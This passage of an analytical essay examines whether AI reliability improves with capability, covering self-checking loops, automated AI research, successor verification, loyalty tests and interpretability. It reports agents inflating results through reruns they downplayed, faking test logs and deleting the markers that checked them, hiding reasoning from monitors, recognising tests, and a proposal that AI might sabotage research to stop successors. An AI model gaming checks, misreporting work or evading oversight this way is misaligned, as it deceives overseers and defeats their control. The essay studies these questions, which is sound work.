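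The uneven progress on Princeton's twelve measures adds to this case. Rabanser and colleagues think calibration and rule-following may have improved because developers trained for them, although the companies keep too much of their training secret for outsiders to confirm this. If they are right, consistency and discrimination might also improve once developers target them, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

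Success by this route would be excellent for the city, but it would count against the trend claim as people usually state it, because the improvement would come from separate effort. The boundary between separate effort and capability training is blurred. A developer that rewards a model for every task it completes is training for capability, and the model will also fail less often on repeated attempts. Properties that nobody trains for are a better test. Consistency and discrimination may be examples, and they have improved little in two years. But Rabanser and colleagues allow that these properties may be harder to improve, in which case their slow progress is weaker evidence about whether capability would have been enough.

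All this counts less against the possibility claim, because that claim allows for engineering that a system does for itself, and AI agents already carry out a growing share of their developers' research. A capable enough agent could notice that it was inconsistent, build a training programme to correct this, and apply it to its successor. To train the successor, it would have to tell good results from bad ones. It can do that when a program crashes or a proof checker rejects a step. But when it misdiagnoses a problem with a pump, it may have only the judgement that produced the mistake to check the diagnosis with.

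## Checking one's own work, and problems with no automatic check

An AI agent can benefit from reviewing its own work, even with the same judgement that produced it, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. An operator who couldn't work out why a pump was overheating may still see that a blocked inlet isn't the cause, because the flow is normal. Developers use this difference by having a system repeatedly judge its own answers and revise the ones it rejects, or by retraining it on the ones it accepts so that the next version produces more like them.

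### How far the loop can go

Suppose a system's answers are right with probability p, and its judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among accepted answers, the odds of being right are

p/(1 − p) × a/b.

If p is the share of a model's answers that are right, and a judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the ratio a/b is one way to measure the gap between producing and judging, which researchers call the *generator-verifier gap*. When p is 60%, a is 90% and b is 30%, the odds that an answer is right triple once the judge accepts it, so 82% of accepted answers are right. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve the odds, however strict it is. For a proof checker, b is practically zero, so a/b is very large.

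An average value of b can hide kinds of mistakes that the judge usually misses. Suppose the waterworks AI gets 60% of its pump diagnoses right. Another 30% contain mistakes that its judge catches 90% of the time. The last 10% come from a false assumption that the judge also makes, such as that a noisy pump always has a worn bearing, so the judge accepts 90% of them, the same rate as for right diagnoses. The developers retrain the system on the diagnoses the judge accepts, and the new version makes each kind of diagnosis in the same proportion as in that training data.

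| Diagnoses | At first | After one round | After two | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 81.8% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| Wrong, and the judge shares the mistake | 10% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Wrong, and the judge usually notices | 30% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The system stalls at about 86%, and the shared mistake becomes more common than it was at the start. Anyone who watched only the judge would see steady progress, because the share of diagnoses it accepts rises from 66% to 90%. To find the mistake, someone has to open a noisy pump and look at the bearing. A model that judges its own work is especially likely to miss mistakes like this, though separate models share many errors too.

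### From failed self-correction to self-checked proofs

In 2023 language models were bad at judging their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems, then check its solutions for mistakes and improve them. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%.

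When the researchers used an answer key to stop GPT-3.5 from revising answers that were already right, its accuracy rose to 84.3%. So the model could often repair a wrong answer but couldn't identify which answers were wrong. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on an answer key in this way, so they overstated how well the models could judge their own answers.

Two years later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which proof checkers cannot process. They first used proofs graded by people to train a verifier to predict the grades and list the faults. Since a verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults, they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. Then they trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier rated highly,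 and rewarded it for grading its own proofs honestly. Without such training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof. This let them label new training examples without human graders. Using a lot of computation per problem, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

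This is a real improvement on 2023, and it shows that a loop can work without a mechanical checker. It still needed human grades to start, and those grades were a good standard to learn from because mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is right.

Self-checking in mathematics still lets some errors through. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts, a small share of the total, the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised fourteen others.

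### What the famous proofs show about judgement

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page. The problem, then 80 years old, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. That October another OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

Results like these take more than skill at small, checkable steps. A mathematician also has to decide which early idea is worth a week of work, and no program can confirm that decision at the time. The models have evidently learned to make such decisions well, which is the best evidence that skill on checkable tasks comes with some judgement.

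But in mathematics the final result can be checked, even if the choices along the way cannot. A developer can reward a model for the choices that led to a valid proof, and over many problems this favours good judgement. At the waterworks, the benefit of monitoring lead as well as chlorine might become clear only after twenty years, or never. The proofs don't show whether judgement learned from quick, certain results carries over to decisions like that.

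### How well AI does AI research

AI research is a good place to look for such transfer because only some of its tasks come with a score. It is also the work a system would have to do to make its successors more reliable.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, using eight research problems on subjects such as selecting training data. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out and reported the result. Each run had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with processor time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

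This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way, and has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Efficiency can grow faster than quality because a model that matches the experts' best score in 10 hours instead of 20 has doubled its efficiency, even if its final score is no higher.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to check, with quick feedback, so their result provides little evidence about research without a score. They also used an auditor built on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, and it flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models, including Opus 5.5. People confirmed whatever the auditor flagged, but an auditor like this would miss any cheating that Opus 5.5 doesn't recognise as cheating.

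*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that still had a score but required a new idea. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a model. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

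These models had an automatic score, so the lack of a checker can't explain the whole shortfall. Newer models whose training data probably described the human method also fell short of it, which suggests that both coming up with an idea and carrying it out are hard.

The two models' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate the results, so better judgement would not have fixed the problem.

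Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no automatic score to measure its progress. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles a model's training data. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and processors for experiments for each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

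The two agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then reported the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unused.

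The agents were better at checking their work than at doing the research. On five occasions a subordinate agent misreported a result, and the coordinating agent caught it every time. An AI reviewer rejected the drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The process failed at revision, because the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to redesign the study.

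Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection. Their experiment suggests that b is low but doesn't measure a, and a useless reviewer that rejected everything would also have a low b.

The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. The original authors had spent months on their questions, while the AI had six days. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, which makes it less likely that the choice of model or software caused the failures.

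The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the everyday tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. The Rundown AI reports the main estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so better models probably don't account for all of the increase.

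Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The difficulty of a task evidently matters as well as whether it can be checked automatically. Engineers can test inference code automatically, yet agents did worse on it than on watching training runs for signs of trouble, which seems to call for judgement.

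### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between the 2026 proofs and the two rejected papers supports this claim, but not independently, because all three researchers also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

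The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Showing that would require giving successive models the same open-ended tasks, and grading two papers once doesn't do this. Performance on open-ended work may well be rising, but more slowly. Owen and Bye expect that recent models would score far better on their test than those of a year earlier, and OpenAI's success rates doubled in seven months, though the mix of tasks changed.

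Progress is easier to track when tasks are well defined. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on such tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that these gains may not carry over to research whose goals are less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

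Outside AI research, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standards that Epoch applies to people. Such work therefore can't be called out of AI's reach, but that score is far too low for similar work in running a waterworks.

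### Which reliability problems have a checker

Keeping a waterworks reliable involves problems of both kinds, and some in between:

| Task | What confirms the answer | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the dosing program never exceeds its limit | A proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Find an input that crashes the program | Running the program on that input | Seconds |
| Make the controller perform better in a simulator | The simulator's score, if the simulator is accurate | Minutes |
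| Predict which water mains will burst | The mains themselves | Years |
| Decide whether homes or the fire service come first in a drought | People's judgement, and they may disagree | No fixed time |
| Notice a danger that the specification omits | Perhaps nothing, until it does harm | Possibly too late |

A capable AI can practise the tasks at the top of the table, such as the proofs for 123 software libraries, millions of times, and its work on them should keep improving as models do. Its work on the water mains can be checked with equal certainty, but the results come slowly. If the city has 1,000 mains and 1% burst each year, the AI gets about ten bursts a year to learn from. It could also learn from other cities' records, as long as their soil and pipes are similar.

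The simulator needs the most care, because it checks a slightly different question from the one the city cares about. An AI that practises against it will improve at whatever the simulator rewards, including any errors in it, so the score will keep rising whether or not the results get better for the city.

Specifying what the system must do and deciding that the tests are good enough both fall near the bottom of the table. The trend claim therefore depends on progress in judgement as well as in proof, and the 2026 studies have found much less progress in judgement.

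### Could people recognise a right answer?

Many AI developers hope that AI will do much of the research needed to align more powerful AI. OpenAI writes in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. It adds that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that people can do that job. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, they argue that aligning a superintelligence would require understanding intelligence far better than scientists have managed in seventy years, and that an AI able to do that would be clever enough to deceive. People would then be unable to tell its correct solutions from its mistakes, or its honest solutions from traps. Yudkowsky and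 Soares call this a secondary argument against the plan, but it bears most directly on checking.

They add that spotting flaws doesn't remove them. Developers could reject one plan after another until the AI produced one too complicated for them to fault. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 100 is sound, and reviewers accept every sound plan but also 5% of the unsound ones. If developers keep asking until a plan passes, that plan will be sound only 17% of the time. Asking for more plans doesn't change that figure, but it would rise to 91% if the reviewers accepted only one unsound plan in 1,000. An AI trying to deceive the reviewers will produce the kind of unsound plan they are most likely to accept.

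Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence is that specialists can't agree on good plans even now, when everyone is human, nobody is trying to fool them, and they have years to think. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give this some support in *TASTE*. They had experienced safety researchers compare research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the comparisons about which the researchers felt strongly confident. Even on the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

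But these researchers were judging proposals before anyone had carried them out, and a finished experiment is usually much easier to judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on this difference in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, a careful defence of the plan. He separates empirical alignment research, where experiments can show whether an idea works, from conceptual research, where neither experiments nor proofs settle much. He thinks people have a real chance of checking automated empirical work about as well as they check other sciences.

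Automated empirical research could then make conceptual research safer to delegate. For example, it could test whether a model trained to be honest on questions with known answers stays honest on questions without them. It could also improve the tools for reading a model's reasoning, so that people could judge how an AI reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Carlsmith worries that this could fail because AI systems might sabotage the research or developers might not leave enough time for it.

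His plan does not require anyone to recognise a complete solution at a glance, which answers part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They could reply that the steps people can check will run out before the problem is solved, and that by then the AI will be capable enough to deceive. Neither side has evidence about systems that capable.

There is now evidence about less capable ones. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a real alignment problem, which was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They measured success by the fraction of the performance gap that a method recovers:

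(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

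The agents' best method also worked on new problems in mathematics and coding, while another worked only in mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the agents' leading ideas to a full-size Claude model, performance rose by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they applied the idea badly. The agents also kept finding ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as repeating a run with different random settings and keeping the luckiest result. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the old ones were blocked.

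Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. At this level, people can still check work more easily than they could produce it. Wen and colleagues expect that gap to narrow, and warn that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest training agents to keep their work understandable, and think the main bottleneck is now designing tests that agents can't game.

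Wen and colleagues also hope that a general solution to this problem would open up research that has no automatic score. Such a solution would let a strong model learn from a weak judge without inheriting all the judge's blind spots, which is what the stalled loop at the waterworks lacks. But calculating the recovered fraction requires the correct answers. Nobody has those for a question that only the AI could answer, so people would have to trust the method because it had worked on questions they could check.

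## Verifying changes to itself and its successors

An AI that rewrites itself is in much the same position as people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Suppose the waterworks system writes an improved version of itself every night. Before handing over the pumps, it needs good reason to think that its successor will keep the water safe. It can't get that by working out every dose the successor would order, because then it would already be as good at the job. Similarly, a chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat her without predicting the grandmaster's moves, which would require her to play equally well.

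*New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a system could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The announcement calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares concentrate on systems that act only on proof. Real systems are unlikely to work this way, but proof gives an exact model of how one reasoner might trust another without predicting its choices. The current system could rely on its successor's proofs, even those it would never have found itself, as long as it could show that whatever the successor proves is true.

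Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found in 2013 that an AI system can't prove that everything its successor proves is true if the successor uses the same logic. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that can describe its own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and let Prov(P) be the statement "T proves P". One might expect T to prove

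Prov(P) → P

for every statement P, since this only expresses that T's proofs can be relied on. Löb's theorem is that T proves this implication only if T also proves P itself.

The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves Prov(P) → P.

1. T can show that if L is provable, then "Prov(L) → P" is provable, because that is what L states.
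2. T can also show that if L is provable, then Prov(L) is provable, because T can check any proof of L.
3. Together, these show that if L is provable, so is P. Since T proves Prov(P) → P, it follows that if L is provable, then P.
4. That conclusion is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. Having proved L, T can also prove Prov(L), and P follows from the third step.

Now let P be a false statement such as 0 = 1. If T could prove that "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", T would prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove even its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

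### Why a system cannot vouch for an equal

Suppose the waterworks system takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b is safe. It designs a successor that finds proofs much faster but follows the same rule, and tries to approve it as follows:

1. The successor takes action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

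The system can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line has the form Prov(P) → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved the implication for all actions, T would also prove that pouring 40 milligrams of chlorine into every litre is safe. So the system would have to examine the successor's actions one by one, which it was trying to avoid. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

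The second line may still be true, and the city's engineers may have good reason to believe it. But no consistent T contains the general proof the system needs, so getting better at finding proofs won't help. This obstacle arises even for a single successor that the system designed itself, whereas Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs.

The obstacle arises when the successor's safety depends on its own reasoning being sound. It doesn't prevent the system from proving other things about the successor, such as that the safeguard will cap its doses at 4.

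### Partial solutions and what they cost

One solution is for each system to use a stronger logic than its successor. If T₁ contains T and also the rule that whatever T proves is true, a system using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that every successor then has a weaker theory than its maker. A waterworks system that rewrote itself nightly for five years would need to start about 1,826 levels above the theory its last version would use. Adding levels is easy, so this might be acceptable for a job with a fixed end, but the last version could not approve a successor even if the city needed one.

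According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also gives two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. So, in theory, the decline in deductive power doesn't always end the sequence.

Too much trust in successors causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares discuss as the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the system must flush a water main at some point. It proves that its successor will do this, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever flushes the main. A deadline would fix this example, but not every goal has one.

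*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests instead limiting what the successor may do. If the successor can only search for proofs, the original system can check each proof before acting and doesn't need to trust the successor. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, much as Tegmark and Omohundro would keep the proof checker outside the AI's control. This seems the most practical solution, but the system can't improve the protected parts or take good actions that lack a proof.

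The obstacle also affects theories of belief, many of which assume that an agent accepts what follows from its beliefs, believes whatever it can prove, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. These assumptions, combined with sentences that refer to themselves, are enough to prove Löb's theorem. An agent that is also certain it never believes a contradiction will then believe one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds this inconsistency in several standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and offers two weaker logics that avoid it.

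Another way to avoid the obstacle is for agents to reason probabilistically. Demski and two co-authors credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Their 2025 paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. These results concern idealised agents and don't provide a way to inspect a neural network.

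Small error rates also compound when a system accepts some doubt about each rewrite. If each of 1,826 rewrites independently has a 99.99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that all of them do is 83%. At 99.9% each, it falls to 16%.

### Two Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a system that changes itself only after finding a proof that it should. While the machine works, part of its program searches for a proof that switching to a new program would bring higher expected utility than carrying on, and the machine switches if it finds one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents of this kind must assume in advance how likely each possible environment is. If the waterworks machine's assumptions gave no weight to old lead pipes, it could correctly prove from those assumptions that a rewrite was an improvement,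 and then harm the people who have such pipes.

The machine also seems to meet Löb's obstacle when the new program would keep rewriting itself by the same rule, because the machine would have to rely on proofs it hadn't seen. Engineers run into a simpler difficulty long before that, since hardly any useful change to a complicated AI system comes with a proof that it will be beneficial.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which uses tests instead of proofs. It began with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent examined records of its failures, then proposed and made a change to its own code. A fixed program then tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. Later agents could descend from any agent in the archive, not only the best.

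After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, and the gains came from the software around it, such as better editing tools and a procedure for trying several solutions and comparing them.

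Some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run, and wrote fake logs to match. The researchers began scoring agents on how rarely they did this, using markers in the logs that recorded real use of the tools. The system became much better at programming, but one agent defeated this check by removing the code that produced the markers, which gave it a perfect score. The researchers discovered this by reading the changes the agent had made.

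Tests of this size also can't support much confidence in a successor, since a system that passes 200 tasks in a row could still plausibly fail 1.5% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions adds a further error, because its score will tend to overstate its true success rate. Suppose 100 rewrites all have a true success rate of 50%, and each takes a 200-task test. By luck alone, the best will typically score about 59%. A fresh test would expose this if the system hadn't adapted to that test too.

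### Resets, supervision and loyalty tests

Forethought's report on lock-in suggests how an institution might keep its AI systems loyal for a very long time without proving anything about them. The report's main concern is that learning can change a system's goals. Those goals may be mixed up with the rest of the system's knowledge, as they seem to be in people, or they may depend on concepts whose meaning shifts. For example, "safe water" might come to mean something else to a system after it has read a thousand reports on chemistry.

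The basic remedy is to give less power to systems that have learned a lot than to systems that have changed little. An institution can reset a system to a well-tested state whenever the job allows. When the job requires long experience, copies that have spent much less time on the job supervise the experienced system and approve each new design. For important decisions, the institution can start several copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. If the copies disagree for no good reason, the institution can choose a safe option, such as keeping yesterday's dosing program.

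Before promoting a changed system, the institution tests its loyalty in simulated crises, including ones where it would benefit from disloyalty. The system may behave well only because it has noticed the test, so testers need simulations it can't tell apart from real work.

The report's case for these tests explicitly assumes that the tested AI would typically be no more competent than its testers. Testers as capable as the AI can spot any flaw that would reveal a simulation, and can understand why a suspicious action would do harm. A successor more capable than its maker breaks this assumption. It might notice clues the testers didn't know they had left, or choose a plan whose danger they couldn't see. The method therefore works best for keeping a system as it is and worst for making it more capable, which fits the report's focus on stability and its assumption of roughly human-level AI.

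Forethought answers that an institution could either stop improving its AI or improve it in small steps, using several testers and more processing power to check each slightly stronger system. Its report presents the small steps as a hope. Extra testers help when a check can be split into parts, as in reading a long program, but much less when the same trick would fool them all.

Smaller steps also mean more steps. If each successor is 5% more capable on some scale, a hundredfold gain takes 95 handovers. With a 1% chance of approving a disloyal successor each time, the chance that every handover goes well is 38%. Halving the step size to 2.5% would require 187 handovers, so it would help only if it cut the risk at each handover by more than half. An early mistake would be especially serious, because the disloyal system would then help to test the next one.

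Even testers as capable as the system can't try every input. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. A system could therefore behave well until it saw the factors of a particular number that no tester could factor. The testers couldn't produce that input, but the system would recognise it at once by multiplying the factors. Forethought suggests supervising a system closely whenever such an input appears, and examining the system's internals.

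### Looking inside the successor

Forethought expected that an institution could probably develop AI it understood well if it was willing to devote a lot of resources to doing so. The institution could select systems that were easier to interpret and have many AI copies each analyse a small part of a network. Testers could then check whether a system was trying to work out if it was being tested, or look for its goals directly.

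This work is called *interpretability*, and its recent record is mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Its newer monitoring tools already run in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind.

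Lindsey also gives evidence against the trend claim. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In this respect, greater capability has made models harder to check, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Translating that hidden thinking into text can recover some of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a snapshot of another's internal activity, and a third to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. A closer match earned a higher reward. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed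 it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Forethought wanted testers to look for this warning sign.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction, though, and doesn't directly require a description to be true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods. Both helper models start as copies of the model under study. That keeps the interpreter's ability close to the subject's, which may ease the problem of testers being weaker than the models they test, but the copies could share a blind spot with the original.

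Some researchers think networks are easier to read than the field had believed. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and only about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

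Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. If the figures hold up, they remove a major reason for pessimism, but knowing what each neuron does is still far from enough to predict what a whole network will do. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An auditor would have to trace many such combinations of neurons to decide whether a successor was genuinely loyal. A more capable AI could do far more of this work, but its successor would probably be larger too.

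### A reason for AI not to improve itself

An AI system that can't verify its successor might not build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry that a more capable AI could pursue different goals from theirs at their expense, and an AI considering an improved version of itself would face the same danger. Salib says that words such as "fear" can be read as metaphors, because the argument only requires the AI to act as if it had reasons. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument in two paragraphs.

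Salib argues that an AI would not gain an advantage over people by copying its own training objective into its successor, because training often produces goals that differ from the objective. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce. When researchers put it where keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys. A successor trained on the same objective could learn yet another goal, and the first AI would regard that as a failure even if the successor opened more chests.

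Exact copies aren't automatically safe either. Suppose the waterworks AI has learned to keep the pressure high in its own district. A copy in the next district would have the same goal for that district, and the two would compete for water from the same reservoir.

What an AI does depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

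| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor |
| Recognise the risk, align, improve | Wait until it has all three |
| Improve, recognise the risk, align | Start improving, then stop until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, recognise the risk | Improve without a pause |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improve as soon as it can |

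Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that a successor might have different goals, which most people can understand. Improving an AI also takes advanced research skill. Aligning a successor comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable AI with the right goals. He therefore expects progress to level off at around human ability if the decision is left to AI systems.

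The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show how long the gaps would be. An AI might also find improvements that hardly threaten its goals, such as faster processors or a better search tool. Salib agrees that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but he thinks a great increase in speed might itself change an AI's priorities. He also thinks better hardware could require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, but an AI that could rent more computers wouldn't need to build one.

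A stronger reply is that the AI may not get to decide whether a more capable successor is built. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level because companies and countries fear falling behind their rivals. Developers already use their current models to help build the next ones. Progress hasn't levelled off since 2024, which is little evidence of what AI systems would choose but shows that an AI's reluctance might matter little. This matters for the city because someone may install a successor before anyone, human or AI, can verify it. If so, the timing claim fails even if an AI could eventually learn to verify it.

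Salib also suggests that reluctant AI systems might work together to stop people from building stronger ones, by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code. He presents this as a possible protection for humanity. But developers who use AI to test new models would then depend on systems with a reason to falsify the results.

### What the AI counts as a flaw

Salib's AI could improve itself but has a reason not to. Similarly, an AI might be able to fix a flaw but have no motive to. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI will eventually be able to redesign itself, and that it will then fix whatever it regards as a flaw. If it doesn't already care about human welfare, it probably won't regard that indifference as a flaw.

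Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, which would probably make him more dangerous rather than kinder. Some people do grow kinder as they learn more about themselves, but the two writers attribute this to motives those people already had. An AI might also use its new freedom to remove a trait its makers valued. If developers had managed to give it something like curiosity, it might replace that with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

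Suppose the waterworks AI has learned to keep complaints low, and it detects that its honest warnings about lead produce hundreds of angry calls. The city considers those warnings one of the system's best features, but they are a defect given the AI's goal. A more capable version would be better at removing them, and might even prove that its successor would never issue one.

The argument doesn't rule out that developers might give an AI the right idea of a flaw. If they did, greater capability would help the AI find and repair failures the developers had missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are unlikely to succeed by default, but that is a claim about training methods, which this argument alone can't establish.

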